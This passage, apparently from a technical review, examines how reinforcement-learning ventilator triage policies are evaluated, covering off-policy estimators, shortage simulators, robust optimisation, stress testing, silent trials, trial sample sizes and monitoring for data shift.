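Doubly robust estimation did worse than either of the methods it combines, despite its theoretical advantage. Fitted Q evaluation was the most accurate but also the slowest, because each candidate needs its own evaluation network. Tang and Wiens used weighted importance sampling to make a shortlist and fitted Q evaluation to pick from it, which gave similar or better choices with less computation. Their data came from a policy that chose treatments at random, so every action was well represented. Rankings from hospital records would probably be less reliable.

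The winning policy's estimated value is likely to be too high, for the same reason that the highest of several uncertain Q-values is. If 96 policies were equally good and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors, the one with the highest estimate would appear about 2.5 standard errors better than it was. The errors are usually related, which reduces the effect, but researchers still need a third set of patients to evaluate the winning policy. Lee and colleagues used their 2019 admissions for this.

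*High-confidence off-policy evaluation* then asks how bad the policy could plausibly be. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) defines it as finding a lower bound on the policy's value that is correct with a chosen probability. *Safe policy improvement* turns the bound into a rule for adopting policies. In the version that *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes, a new policy replaces the current one only if

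V − C × (standard error) > value of current practice

A larger C makes the rule more cautious. If several policies pass, the rule selects the one with the highest lower bound. If none passes, current practice continues. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a variant that also considers mixtures, such as following the learned policy 30% of the time and current practice otherwise. A mixture is closer to the data than the learned policy is, so it can pass when the learned policy fails.

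The two clinical studies show how much the rule depends on the estimate it uses. The steroid policy would pass easily because its lower bound of 1.91 is above the clinicians' upper bound of 1.87, although neither value is possible on the stated scale. The diuretic policy would narrowly fail for patients overall because the interval for its benefit extends just below zero. It would pass with a one-sided 5% test, which Lee and colleagues also used.

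The rule also rejects good policies when data are scarce. Suppose survival is about 80% under a new policy, and a hospital wants to confirm an improvement of 3.4 percentage points over current practice, whose survival rate is already known. The hospital needs an effective sample of about 530 patients for a 95% confidence interval on the difference to exclude zero. If only 12% of patient histories match the new policy, it needs about 4,400 patients, even without the complications of a shared supply. A hospital in the second week of a crisis would have far too little data and would keep its existing protocol.

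A learned triage policy has to beat the protocol the hospital would otherwise use, so the hospital has to estimate that protocol's value under the same conditions. Current practice is the wrong comparison if clinicians ventilate everyone, because no policy can do that in a shortage.

### From past patients to crisis patients

All of these methods estimate how well a policy would have worked in the hospital that produced the records, so even a perfect estimate does not account for crisis shift. Gazi and colleagues identify large changes between one use of a system and the next as one of the two main obstacles to reinforcement learning in practice.

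If only the mix of patients changes, reweighting can help. Kato, Uehara and Yasui (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift*, combine the usual importance weights with a second weight for each patient:

second weight = share of such patients in the new population / share in the records

Suppose COVID-19 patients make up 12.2% of a hospital's records, as in the ventilator study's dataset, but the hospital expects them to make up a third of its patients in a surge. To match that mix, each COVID-19 patient in the records gets a weight of 2.73 and every other patient gets 0.76. If a policy's estimated survival rate is 60% for COVID-19 patients and 80% for the others, the weighting lowers its overall estimate from 77.6% to 73.3%.

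This correction is only as good as the forecast of who will arrive. It also reduces the effective sample size, from 1,000 patients to about 710 with these weights, and to about 150 if COVID-19 patients made up 90% of the surge. The weights can't be calculated for a disease that is absent from the records, because the formula would divide by zero.

Shared ventilators make the loss of effective sample size far greater, because researchers would have to reweight whole days instead of single patients. With 12 independent arrivals a day and a third of them expected to have COVID-19, the effective sample is about 1.5% of the recorded days. Any disagreements between the policy and staff would reduce it further.

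Reweighting also assumes that a patient given a particular treatment will do as well as similar patients did in the past data. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) states this assumption explicitly, allowing the mix of patients and the policy to change but not the outcomes for a given patient and action. A new disease that triples the time patients like E need on a ventilator would violate this assumption. Reweighting would count these patients more often, but it would still use their old four-day stays and so continue to favor a policy that puts E ahead of F.

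Giving more weight to recent records can help when conditions change slowly. But *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025) warns that this leads to large errors when the period of interest is far from the period the data cover. At the start of a crisis, the most recent records still describe ordinary care.

A more cautious approach is to calculate a policy's worst result over a range of possible changes. *The Evidence Ladder* warns that this gives "false comfort" if the range doesn't include what actually happens. For a ventilator policy, the range should include longer stays, higher demand and a different mix of patients. A simulator can vary all three before matching days appear in the records, though someone still has to decide how long stays might become.

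## Testing allocation policies under simulated shortages

Off-policy evaluation relies on days when staff happened to do what the new policy would have done. A simulator doesn't require such days because the policy makes every decision, but its designers have to specify what happens after each one. Nearly all the evidence on ventilator triage rules comes from simulators.

### How a triage simulator works

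Triage simulators that follow a shortage over time work much like the Northwestern simulator, which draws past patients at random, though others replay real admissions on their original dates. Suppose a hospital has 250 ventilators, 244 are in use and ten new patients arrive. The policy chooses six to get a ventilator, and the program simulates the course of their illness from their own hospital records. It removes the other four and usually counts them as dead. The program repeats these steps until the shortage ends, then counts the survivors.

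Walsh and colleagues built a detailed simulator of this kind from the 2,365 New York patients. They kept the real dates, so the simulated surge rises and falls as the real one did. Triage happens at 10 a.m., and a ventilator that becomes free later in the day is not reassigned until the next morning. Rationing stops after two consecutive days with spare ventilators. They ran eight strategies 10,000 times each: a lottery, first come first served, New York's guideline, a refinement of it, and protocols from Maryland, Pennsylvania, California and Saskatchewan.

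Some of the inputs to such a simulator are data and others are assumptions:

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Who needed a ventilator, and when | Records |
| Days on the ventilator, and survival with it | Records |
| Survival without a ventilator | Assumption |
| The point at which rationing starts | Assumption |
| Measurements missing from the records | Assumption, usually that they were normal |
| Effect of overstretched staff on survival | Usually left out, beyond what is already in the records |

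Walsh and colleagues filled short gaps in the ventilator records, which added about 2% of the patient-days. They also dropped a few of the protocols' criteria, such as Saskatchewan's exclusion for "advanced and irreversible immunocompromise", because they could not write them as rules a program could check.

In the main version of the simulation, every refused patient dies. In a sensitivity analysis, refused patients who survived in reality die in 70% or 90% of runs. The 2026 paper describes the method and leaves the survival results for a later paper. The averages in those results will omit the 5% of runs with the longest crises, so a strategy that occasionally lets a shortage drag on would look better than it is.

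### Simulations with pairs of patients

Earlier studies used a much simpler design that did not simulate shortages over time. Bhavani and colleagues, for example, drew pairs of COVID-19 patients, with one ventilator for each pair, and also compared survival by race. Under a lottery, survival did not differ significantly between racial groups. Under the SOFA protocol, 29% of Black patients survived, compared with 33% of all patients. Under the multiprinciple protocol, 29% of Black patients survived, compared with 34% of all patients.

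Black patients had an average SOFA score of 9.2, compared with 7.5 for White patients, and 20.9% of Black patients had a severe chronic illness, compared with 9.3% of White patients. Both differences lowered Black patients' priority for a ventilator. But they survived about as often as other patients when they had an equal chance of getting one, so the scores seem to have exaggerated how much more likely they were to die.

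*Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, about a third of them with COVID-19. It compared five protocols with a lottery. The table gives the extra lives saved per 1,000 patients when there is one ventilator for every two patients.

| Protocol | All patients | Black | Hispanic | White |
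|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year age bands | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
| Colorado (SOFA, chronic illness and age) | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Exact SOFA score | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland (SOFA and chronic illness) | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

New York's rule did poorly partly because it rarely distinguished between patients. In Rochester, 86% of patients were in its top band, so about three-quarters of random pairs would tie and go to a lottery. Maryland's rule has more levels but did even worse. In the Rochester data, patients with higher comorbidity scores were slightly more likely to survive, after adjustment for age and SOFA, so Maryland's extra points for chronic illness may have lowered the priority of the wrong patients.

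Under most protocols, Black and Hispanic patients in Rochester did better than White patients, whereas Black patients in Chicago did worse. The Black and Hispanic patients in Rochester were younger than the White patients and had slightly lower SOFA scores. Herington and colleagues suspect that the area's two large hospital systems serve different populations, and that the patients in their own system are therefore not typical. They describe the New York protocol's near-equal results as "levelling down", because many additional Black and Hispanic patients die and few additional White patients survive. Compared with age bands, the protocol still saves about nine more lives per 1,000 White patients, who make up three-quarters of the total.

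The protocols differed most at about 0.5 ventilators per patient. At 0.9, age bands saved only about five more lives per 1,000 than a lottery. Some such pattern is inevitable, because no rule matters when everyone or no one gets a ventilator, but the study's design also determined how much the differences shrank. Herington and colleagues divided 20 patients into ten pairs. With ten ventilators, the protocol determines which patient in each pair gets one. With 18, both patients in eight pairs get one automatically and the protocol matters in only two pairs, so its advantage must fall to about a fifth. The life-years saved by age bands fell by that much, from 3,419 to 682 per 1,000 patients. A real triage team with 18 ventilators would compare all 20 patients and could refuse the two with the worst prospects, so the choice of protocol probably matters more in mild shortages than these figures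 suggest.

Walsh and colleagues object to the whole approach because it treats patients who arrived months apart as if they had all arrived at once. It also leaves out reassessment, which is part of most protocols, and ignores how long each patient needs the machine.

### A policy small enough to read

Grand-Clément and colleagues looked for a rule learned from data, like a Q-network, but one that staff can read. Their data covered 807 COVID-19 patients who went on ventilators at three Bronx hospitals between March and May 2020, of whom 543 died. The hospitals used at most 253 ventilators at a time for COVID-19 patients and never had to ration.

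They described each patient's illness as a *Markov decision process*, in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the present state and action. Their version uses costs instead of rewards and has three decisions: whether to give a patient a ventilator, whether to continue after 48 hours, and whether to continue after 120 hours. In the simplest version, the state is the SOFA score and whether it is rising or falling. A death has a cost of 100 and a survival a cost of 1, and the cost grows by 10% for each further period on the ventilator. Further adjustments apply to patients refused or taken off a ventilator. The model follows one patient at a time and doesn't count ventilators, so it represents the shortage through the added cost of longer use.

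The expected cost of an action works like a Q-value, except that lower is better and a program calculates it from estimated probabilities. Without further restrictions, the program can start from the last decision and work backwards, picking the action with the lowest expected cost in every state. The result may be an unreadable list, such as continue at a SOFA score of 9, withdraw at 10, continue at 11 and withdraw at 12.

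Grand-Clément and colleagues therefore required each decision to take the form of a small *decision tree*, a short series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose that withdrawing at 10 lowers the cost by 1 unit, and continuing at 11 lowers it by 0.5. The simple rule "withdraw at 10 or more" adds only 0.5 to the cost of following the full list. The program looks for the question that adds the least cost, recalculates the expected costs under that simpler rule, and then moves to the earlier decision. If it simplified everything at the end, the early decisions would be based on later ones that the simplified rules had replaced. Finding the best possible tree is computationally very hard, so the method finds a good tree that may not be the best.

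The tree based on SOFA alone puts patients in the lowest-priority group if they score 11 or more at first, or 10 or more at a later check. To test it, the researchers replayed the surge in two-hour steps, drawing patients at random from the same 807. They assumed that 99% of refused patients would die and that the rest would have the outcome in their records. The results with 180 ventilators follow, with excess deaths counted as those above 543.

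| Rule | Deaths | Excess deaths | Normalised survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted policy | 568.5 | 25.5 | 90.3% |
| SOFA tree | 574.1 | 31.1 | 88.2% |
| New York's 2015 guideline | 582.9 | 39.9 | 84.9% |
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 | 84.0% |

Allocating by the tree led to 22% fewer excess deaths than New York's guideline, a difference of about nine deaths, and 26% fewer than first come, first served. Grand-Clément and colleagues summarize the benefit as up to 25%.

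New York's guideline barely improved on order of arrival. More than 40% of the patients refused at the first decision would have survived on a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients, so the guideline's first refusals were worse than random. This may be because it puts patients with a SOFA score of 0 in the lowest-priority group, on the assumption that they don't need a ventilator. In this cohort, doctors put many people on ventilators while their scores were still very low. All the rules identified patients with poor prospects better after 48 hours of treatment than at the start.

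Adding age to the SOFA tree raised the average number of patients refused from 191.7 to 233.5, and more people died. The researchers suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that, with only 807 patients, each extra input leaves fewer cases from which to estimate each probability. The other, that age may predict COVID-19 deaths poorly, is hard to believe, since the patients who died were on average six years older than the survivors and other studies found age to be the better predictor.

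### Are readable rules worth the lives they cost?

Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that people have to be able to debate a triage rule in public before a hospital uses it. Ethicists disagree about whether age should count, for example, and a black-box policy can keep people from seeing how much it does. Exhausted staff also need a rule they can apply and explain. In the Bronx simulation, the unrestricted policy would have saved 5.6 more people than the decision tree. A hospital might well accept that difference to have a readable rule that fits on a card.

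The tests by Li and colleagues seem to show a much larger loss in survival from using a tree instead of a network, but the comparison put the tree at a disadvantage. Their version of the tree reached only 76.16% normalised survival, about the same as a lottery, while their network reached 85.41%. They tested a version that uses age and body mass index as well as SOFA. In the Bronx, the tree with those inputs refused nobody at the first decision, and refused patients only at the later checks, when it could take ventilators away. The main experiment at Northwestern doesn't allow withdrawal. If Li and colleagues used the tree's first decision, every new patient would have tied and ventilators would have been allocated in order of arrival. If they used one of its later decisions, they applied it to patients at a stage it was not made for.

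The tree was also trained on COVID-19 patients, two-thirds of whom died, and then tested on a population where one in eight had COVID-19 and a quarter died. Its failure is good evidence that a learned rule can perform poorly in another hospital, but weak evidence against readable rules, since the multiprinciple protocol is also readable and reached 81.99% in the same test. A fairer comparison would train a tree on the Northwestern data, under the Northwestern rules, and measure how much that reduced the network's remaining 3.4-point lead.

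### Why the simulations disagree

| Study | Patients | With COVID-19 | Died | Design | Best readable rule tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhavani and colleagues | 998 | 100% | 38% | Pairs | Youngest first |
| Herington and colleagues | 3,707 | 34% | 27% | Pairs | Age bands |
| Grand-Clément and colleagues | 807 | 100% | 67% | Replayed surge, withdrawal allowed | SOFA tree |
| Li and colleagues | 11,773 | 12% | 25% | Queue, no withdrawal | Multiprinciple |

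The results differ most strikingly for age, which was the best guide in both paired studies but not at Northwestern. The Rochester study makes COVID-19 a less likely reason for this difference. Two-thirds of its patients did not have the disease, and when Herington and colleagues varied that share, only the results for the exact SOFA score changed significantly.

Time on the ventilator explains more of the survival gap between the two policies. At Northwestern, youngest-first gave ventilators to 75.7% of patients and the SOFA protocol to 77.9%, because SOFA's patients came off the ventilators sooner. If youngest-first had treated as many people with its success rate per patient unchanged, its normalised survival would have been about 79.6% instead of 77.2%, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap with SOFA's 80.9%. The paired simulations leave out the effect of shorter ventilator use.

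Studies also calculate SOFA scores differently. Bhavani and colleagues used the highest score in the first 24 hours of intensive care, while Herington and colleagues used the score at the time of intubation. White patients averaged 7.5 in the first study and 3.7 in the second. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* warns that taking the worst value changes patients' scores, and that treatment already under way makes scores hard to interpret. Two hospitals following the same written protocol could therefore rank the same patients differently.

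The studies all assume that patients who are refused care nearly always die. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, which compared a priority score with 10,000 random lotteries, makes the same assumption. Their agreement adds no evidence for it, because none of the simulations tests it.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

All the policies so far aim to do well under one set of probabilities, estimated from the past. *Robust optimisation* instead looks for a policy that does acceptably under a whole set of them. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single model P of how patients move between states with a set U of plausible models, and chooses the policy π that achieves

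max over π of [ min over P in U of V(π, P) ]

V(π, P) is the value of policy π if P is the true model. For each policy, the inner step finds the model in the set that gives the lowest value, and the outer step picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

Suppose a hospital is choosing between a policy that favors short stays and a fixed protocol, with these invented figures for normalised survival:

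| Average stay | Short stays first | Fixed protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 85% | 82% |
| 7 days | 81% | 80% |
| 12 days | 60% | 70% |

If the set includes stays of 5 and 7 days, the worst result is 81% for favoring short stays and 80% for the fixed protocol, so favoring short stays is the robust choice. If the set also includes stays of 12 days, the worst results are 60% and 70%, so the fixed protocol becomes the robust choice. Whenever stays turn out normal, the hospital then does three percentage points worse than if it had favored short stays.

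The guarantee covers only models inside the set. A hospital that planned for stays of up to 7 days would expect at least 81%, but would get 60% if the disease caused 12-day stays.

Researchers often build the uncertainty set from confidence intervals, which account for limited data but not for a new disease that changes the recovery rate. If 10 of 20 patients in some state recovered, the 95% interval for the recovery rate is roughly 28% to 72%. If 1,000 of 2,000 recovered, it is 48% to 52%. More records therefore make the set smaller, although they don't make a new disease less likely. If a new disease cuts the recovery rate to 35%, the smaller set excludes that rate, so the hospital with more data has the less protected policy.

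An uncertainty set can also be too wide. Grand-Clément and colleagues decided against a robust version because, with so few patients, the wide intervals would have made the policy too cautious. The usual robust methods add to this caution by choosing the worst probabilities separately for each state. The resulting scenario can combine the highest death rates with the longest stays, even though patients who die early free their machines sooner.

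For a crisis, it makes more sense to build the set from past emergencies than from statistical error. For instance, the German and New York records give realistic values for long stays.

### A stress test for a frozen policy

A stress test measures how bad conditions can get in a crisis before a hospital would have done better with its old protocol than with a policy it trained and froze beforehand. None of these studies tested a frozen Q-network by deliberately worsening conditions. The table describes a possible test for the Northwestern network with 40 ventilators.

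| Input | Normal value | Stress values | How to create them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals | 12 a day | 18 and 24 a day for three weeks | Draw more patients, or copy the shape of a real surge |
| Average stay | 4.8 days | 7 and 12 days | Repeat days in each patient's record |
| Deaths on a ventilator | 25% | 38% and 67% | Turn some recorded survivors into deaths |
| Missing measurements | As recorded | A further 20% and 50% | Delete values and treat them as normal |
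| Capacity | 40 throughout | Falls to 30, or rises to 60 | Change the number partway through |

Which patients are affected, and when, matters as much as the size of each change. To raise deaths from 25% to 38%, the simulation would have to change about one survivor in six to a death. Choosing them at random lowers everyone's chances of survival in proportion, so the ranking by survival hardly changes. A harder test would concentrate the deaths in one group, such as patients with severe lung failure and otherwise healthy organs. The simulation should also lengthen the stays of some patients who look like short-stay patients on their first day. Missing values should be most common at the peak, when staff are busiest. The chance of surviving without a ventilator should also vary from patient to patient, since this variation can make a policy fail even if everything else stays normal.

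Durai Sundaramoorthi, Salih Tutun and colleagues used deep Q-learning to plan how US states could share ventilators, according to Washington University in St. Louis. They tested the program on real demand from three weeks early in the pandemic, and rewarded it for reducing unmet demand, shipping distance and the number of shipments. It did better than their other models. In some cases, shipping purely by need was more effective than letting each state keep a reserve. Unlike a triage study, this one can measure unmet demand without assuming what happens to refused patients. But three weeks of one pandemic is a narrow test. The researchers hope a trained program can be reused in future, which depends on the next emergency spreading in a similar way. Under such a scheme, ventilators would also arrive at or leave a hospital in the middle of a surge, and the Northwestern networks were not trained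 on such changes.

The network and the fixed protocol should face the same simulated patients on the same days, with the same values missing, so that luck affects both. The result to report for each set of conditions is the difference

D = survival under the network − survival under the fixed protocol

The hospital needs to know when D, the network's lead, falls below zero, and an average over all conditions would hide this. Suppose D is 3.4 points when stays average 4.8 days and −2 points when they average 12. If D falls in a straight line, it reaches zero at about 9.3 days. A hospital could then decide in advance not to use the network when stays average more than, say, eight days. The report should also give D for each racial group, since a policy can do better overall while one group does worse.

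A crisis changes several inputs at once, so testing them one at a time is not enough. Doubling arrivals and lengthening stays to 12 days would raise average demand from about 58 ventilators to 288. Giving each of the five inputs a normal value and two stress values produces 243 combinations. Testing each combination ten times under each policy would take 4,860 runs, which is feasible for a simulator that mostly looks up records. In the original tests, random variation between runs was small enough for ten runs to reveal a difference of a few tenths of a point.

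### Why the training simulator is a poor judge

A policy has an advantage when tested in the simulator it was trained in, because it has adapted to that simulator's mistakes. If every patient refused a ventilator dies in the simulator, the network learns to allocate ventilators on that basis, and a test with the same rule will reward it for doing so. The same problem arises if simulated patients arrive at a steady rate or simulated nurses never tire.

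Li and colleagues reduced the problem by testing on later patients, but they kept the same rules for what happens to refused patients. Grand-Clément and colleagues point out that their tests follow patients' real records and do not depend on the estimated probabilities behind the tree. But those records come from the same 807 people, so the tests cannot be used to tell whether the tree suits only them.

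A much stronger test would take a policy trained in one team's simulator and run it in another team's. The Northwestern network could allocate the ventilators in Walsh and colleagues' replay of the New York surge, if the records contain the measurements it needs. That would change the hospital, the disease, the lengths of stay and the pattern of arrivals at once. The network might well do worse than a SOFA protocol there, and it would be better to find out before a crisis. Even if it did better, the test would not show how it treats someone like patient C, who has a good chance without a ventilator, because both simulators count most refused patients as dead.

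## Silent running, monitoring and return to a fixed protocol

Simulations can show that a policy would fail if stays grew longer or demand rose, but they leave out the staff who would use it and the live data it would depend on. To learn about those, a hospital has to run the policy on current patients, ideally in stages that give it a little more influence each time. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* puts this work near the top of a ladder of evidence with six rungs. The ventilator study by Li and colleagues covers the lower ones:

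| Rung | Question for a ventilator policy | Evidence from the ventilator study |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the reward match what the hospital wants? | The researchers chose and varied the weights |
| Identification | Can the records show what each choice does? | Only for patients who get a ventilator |
| Estimation | Does the policy beat the alternatives on average? | Yes, in a simulator |
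| Stress testing | Does it still win when conditions change? | Partly: supply and the risk after refusal |
| Prospective study | Does it help when real staff use it? | None |
| Lifecycle | Does it keep helping? | None |

Later stages of testing do not replace earlier ones. If the records cannot show what happens to patients who are refused care, a smooth trial run on the hospital's computers will not provide that information.

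Most research on learned treatment policies remains in the early stages of testing. A table of intensive-care studies in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) lists several policies as "Retrospective evaluation only", including two for adjusting ventilators.

### Silent running

In silent running, a hospital feeds live data to the network and stores its decisions, but the staff who allocate care never see them. For example, the network would rank each day's patients in the morning, and researchers would later compare the ranking with what staff did and how the patients fared.

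Silent running can expose practical faults that are not visible in old records. For example, a laboratory result in the finished record may have arrived hours after the decision. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials to test how a model performs in conditions that differ from its training data, using an early outcome related to the one that matters. For the ventilator network, the obvious early outcome is time on the ventilator, because most of the network's advantage comes from favoring short stays.

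Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, has tested predictions of length of stay this way. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a model made a prediction at each of 1,052 heart-related admissions in the first half of 2024. Clinicians could not see the predictions, so they could not change the outcome by acting on them.

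The best time to run a ventilator policy silently is while the hospital still has enough machines, because researchers can then see how long each patient stays on a ventilator, including those the network would have refused. They would have to give the network an imaginary limit, such as 40 ventilators, and track which patients would be using them, because each day's choices affect how many are free the next day. This amounts to running the Northwestern simulator on current patients, and it still requires an assumption about what would happen to those the network refuses.

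During silent running, only the staff's decisions are carried out, so the records can't show what would have happened if the network's different choices had been followed. Suppose the network and the staff agree on 90 of 100 patients in a shortage. The outcomes for those 90 can't be used to tell whether the network or the staff choose better. That depends on the other ten, and for them the records show only the results of the staff's choices.

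Those ten are also probably the hardest cases. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026), which proposes a silent test for a sepsis policy, found that the policy agreed with clinicians more often about mildly ill patients than severely ill ones. A high overall agreement rate therefore offers little reassurance.

Silent running also raises an ethical problem. *Transforming sepsis management* points out that hiding potentially useful predictions complicates informed consent and *equipoise*, the genuine uncertainty about which option is better that normally justifies a trial. The problem would get worse if the network kept giving high rankings to patients staff were turning away.

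### Learned policies that have reached the bedside

The AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, has moved further towards clinical use than most such systems. Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in two National Health Service trusts in England, first without showing its recommendations to the doctors on duty, then showing them. In the first stage, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, researchers presented batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors. In the second, they planned to run the system in real time at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 patients and doctors in total, to test whether this was feasible before a large randomized trial.

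That second study was due to finish in June 2023. AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* lists the study's status as unknown and shows no updates to its registry entry since February 2023.

IntelliLung, a European project, is more active. Its system recommends ventilator settings, and CORDIS's *Intelligent Lung Support for Mechanically Ventilated Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* confirms that it uses reinforcement learning. CORDIS later reported that the lead hospital had started recruiting patients. The registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2024) gives a target of 530 patients by December 2027, and in April 2026 three of the five hospitals were recruiting. The main outcome is the share of time that the staff's settings match the system's. This will show how often the system departs from normal practice, but not whether the staff or the system was right when they disagreed.

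Both systems advise on how to treat a patient who already has a bed. Neither decides who gets one.

### Advice to a triage team

At the next stage, a triage team sees the network's ranking but still makes the decision. The hospital can find out whether the ranking arrives in time, whether staff understand it and how often they follow it. From then on, it measures the combined performance of the network and the team. *The Evidence Ladder* calls this combination a joint policy and recommends recording how staff saw each recommendation, how long they took to respond and whether they overrode it.

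Doctors' overrides can make a dangerous network look safe. Suppose the network recommends keeping 100 patients on oxygen masks instead of ventilating them. Doctors notice that 20 of them are struggling to breathe and ventilate them anyway. Four of the other 80 die, so the death rate among patients for whom doctors followed the advice is 5%. If 16 of the 20 struggling patients would have died on a mask, following the advice for everyone would have led to 20 deaths, a rate of 20%.

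The hospital needs both figures because staff may override the network less in a surge. A tired team with 30 decisions to make is more likely to accept the ranking as it stands, which moves the network's results from the first figure toward the second. As a precaution, the team can write down its own choice before seeing the network's, to show how often the ranking changes people's minds. A written reason for each override could also reveal what the network's data leave out.

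Good advice does not always improve survival. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) reviewed ten randomized trials with about 100,000 patients. Eight found that the process of care improved, for example that staff recognized sooner when a patient was getting worse. Only two reported fewer deaths, and both tested warning systems, which alert staff to a problem and leave the treatment to them.

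### How long a controlled comparison would take

Only a controlled comparison can show whether patients do better with the network than with the fixed protocol, but it needs many patients.

In the ventilator study, 25.3% of patients died even with no shortage, so normalised survival of 81.99% under the multiprinciple protocol means that about 61.2% of all patients survive. The network's 85.41% becomes 63.8%. For a trial with two equal arms, the number of patients per arm is approximately

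n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The trial would need roughly 5,600 patients per arm, which would take about 940 days of rationing at 12 admissions a day.

The simulated New York shortage lasted about 15 days, with 674 patients on ventilators. A trial that included all of them would have had about a 10% chance of detecting the network's gain.

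Detecting harm would also take too long. If the network's normalised survival were ten points lower than the protocol's, a trial with 80% power would need about 680 patients per arm and take nearly four months. Counting deaths therefore cannot reveal even a very bad policy soon enough to protect patients in a two-week crisis.

These figures assume that the hospital can randomize individual patients, which it cannot do cleanly when they share ventilators. If the network gives a machine to someone for ten days, patients in the protocol's arm lose it too. The trial would have to randomize whole hospitals or periods of time. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* describes randomizing wards or hospitals as the gold standard for testing decision support, but patients in the same group tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. The required number rises by a factor of

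1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of patients in each group and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. A four-week period at 12 admissions a day has 336 patients. If ρ is only 0.01, the factor is 4.35 and the trial needs about 49,000 patients. Ten health systems of this size would have to ration continuously for more than a year.

Switching one hospital back and forth between the two rules would reduce the number somewhat, because it compares the hospital with itself. But after each switch, patients chosen under the previous rule would still occupy many of the machines for days.

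A more modest trial could keep the protocol and use the network only to break ties. Ties would be common under New York's rule, which put most of the Rochester patients in the same priority group. For each period, the hospital could randomly choose whether to break ties with the network or a lottery. This randomization would be easier to defend because tied patients have the same official priority. The trial would still need many patients and would test a weaker policy than the one in the simulations.

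### Detecting a shift without waiting for outcomes

Once a hospital uses a policy routinely, it has to keep checking that conditions still resemble those in which the policy worked. Patient outcomes are known late, so some monitoring systems detect changes in the model's output instead.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, tested this on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model used 91 features, mostly laboratory tests, scans and administrative data, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. Comparing the 91 features one by one would be unwieldy, so they compared the model's predictions for recent patients with its predictions for earlier ones.

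The comparison is a *two-sample test*, which asks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same source. They used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (average similarity among old predictions) + (average similarity among recent ones) − 2 × (average similarity between old and recent)

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about the same and the result is near zero. If they are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.3. A program can test whether that could be chance by repeatedly mixing the old and recent predictions, splitting them at random and counting how often the result is at least as large.

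Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one period, but a few unusual weeks can go unnoticed in an average over several months. When they moved a 14-day window through the records day by day, they found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. They chose 14 days partly because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks.

The test also detected changes in routine. At one hospital, doctors began ordering two blood tests less often, and the resulting shifts lowered the model's accuracy for some groups. For patients with respiratory disease, the area under the curve fell by 0.12. Busy staff are likely to order fewer tests in a crisis too. Upgrading a third blood test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

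A ventilator unit would have far less data. The Toronto system did best when it tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time. With 12 new patients a day, a unit would need about 83 days to reach that number, and a 14-day window would contain only 168. A test on 168 patients could still detect a large change, but would be more likely to miss a moderate one.

The test also misses some changes, because it checks only the model's outputs. Suppose a new disease keeps patients like E on the ventilator for 12 days instead of 4, but they look the same on arrival as earlier patients did. The network gives them the same values as before, so the test doesn't detect the change.

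To catch this, the hospital has to follow the patients, but it does not have to wait for final outcomes. If 80% of patients like E used to come off the ventilator within six days, and ten of the first 20 are still on it after that time, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.3%. Staff would have a warning within about a week of admitting those patients, well before they knew how many would live.

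### Updating the policy

Subasri and colleagues also let their system retrain the model when it detected a shift. This worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule, and better during the pandemic than leaving the model frozen. They report that the area under the curve rose by 0.44 compared with the frozen model, which is hard to believe. The original model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the patient groups they list, so even if the updated model had reached 0.87, the frozen one would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing. The figure may be a misprint or use another scale, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

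Timing is a bigger obstacle for triage. The best settings updated the model every 120 days, so a 15-day shortage would end before the first update. Each update used the previous 60 days of data to allow for delays in recording outcomes. Retraining for longer made the model forget older patterns and overfit recent ones. The study replayed old records from general wards and never used the system on live patients or in intensive care. Unlike an allocation policy, a model that predicts deaths does not affect its own future data.

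Gazi and colleagues describe real-world reinforcement learning as a cycle in which people use a system, analyze the results offline and then release a revised version. For ventilator allocation, this cycle is better suited to the months between waves than to the days during a wave.

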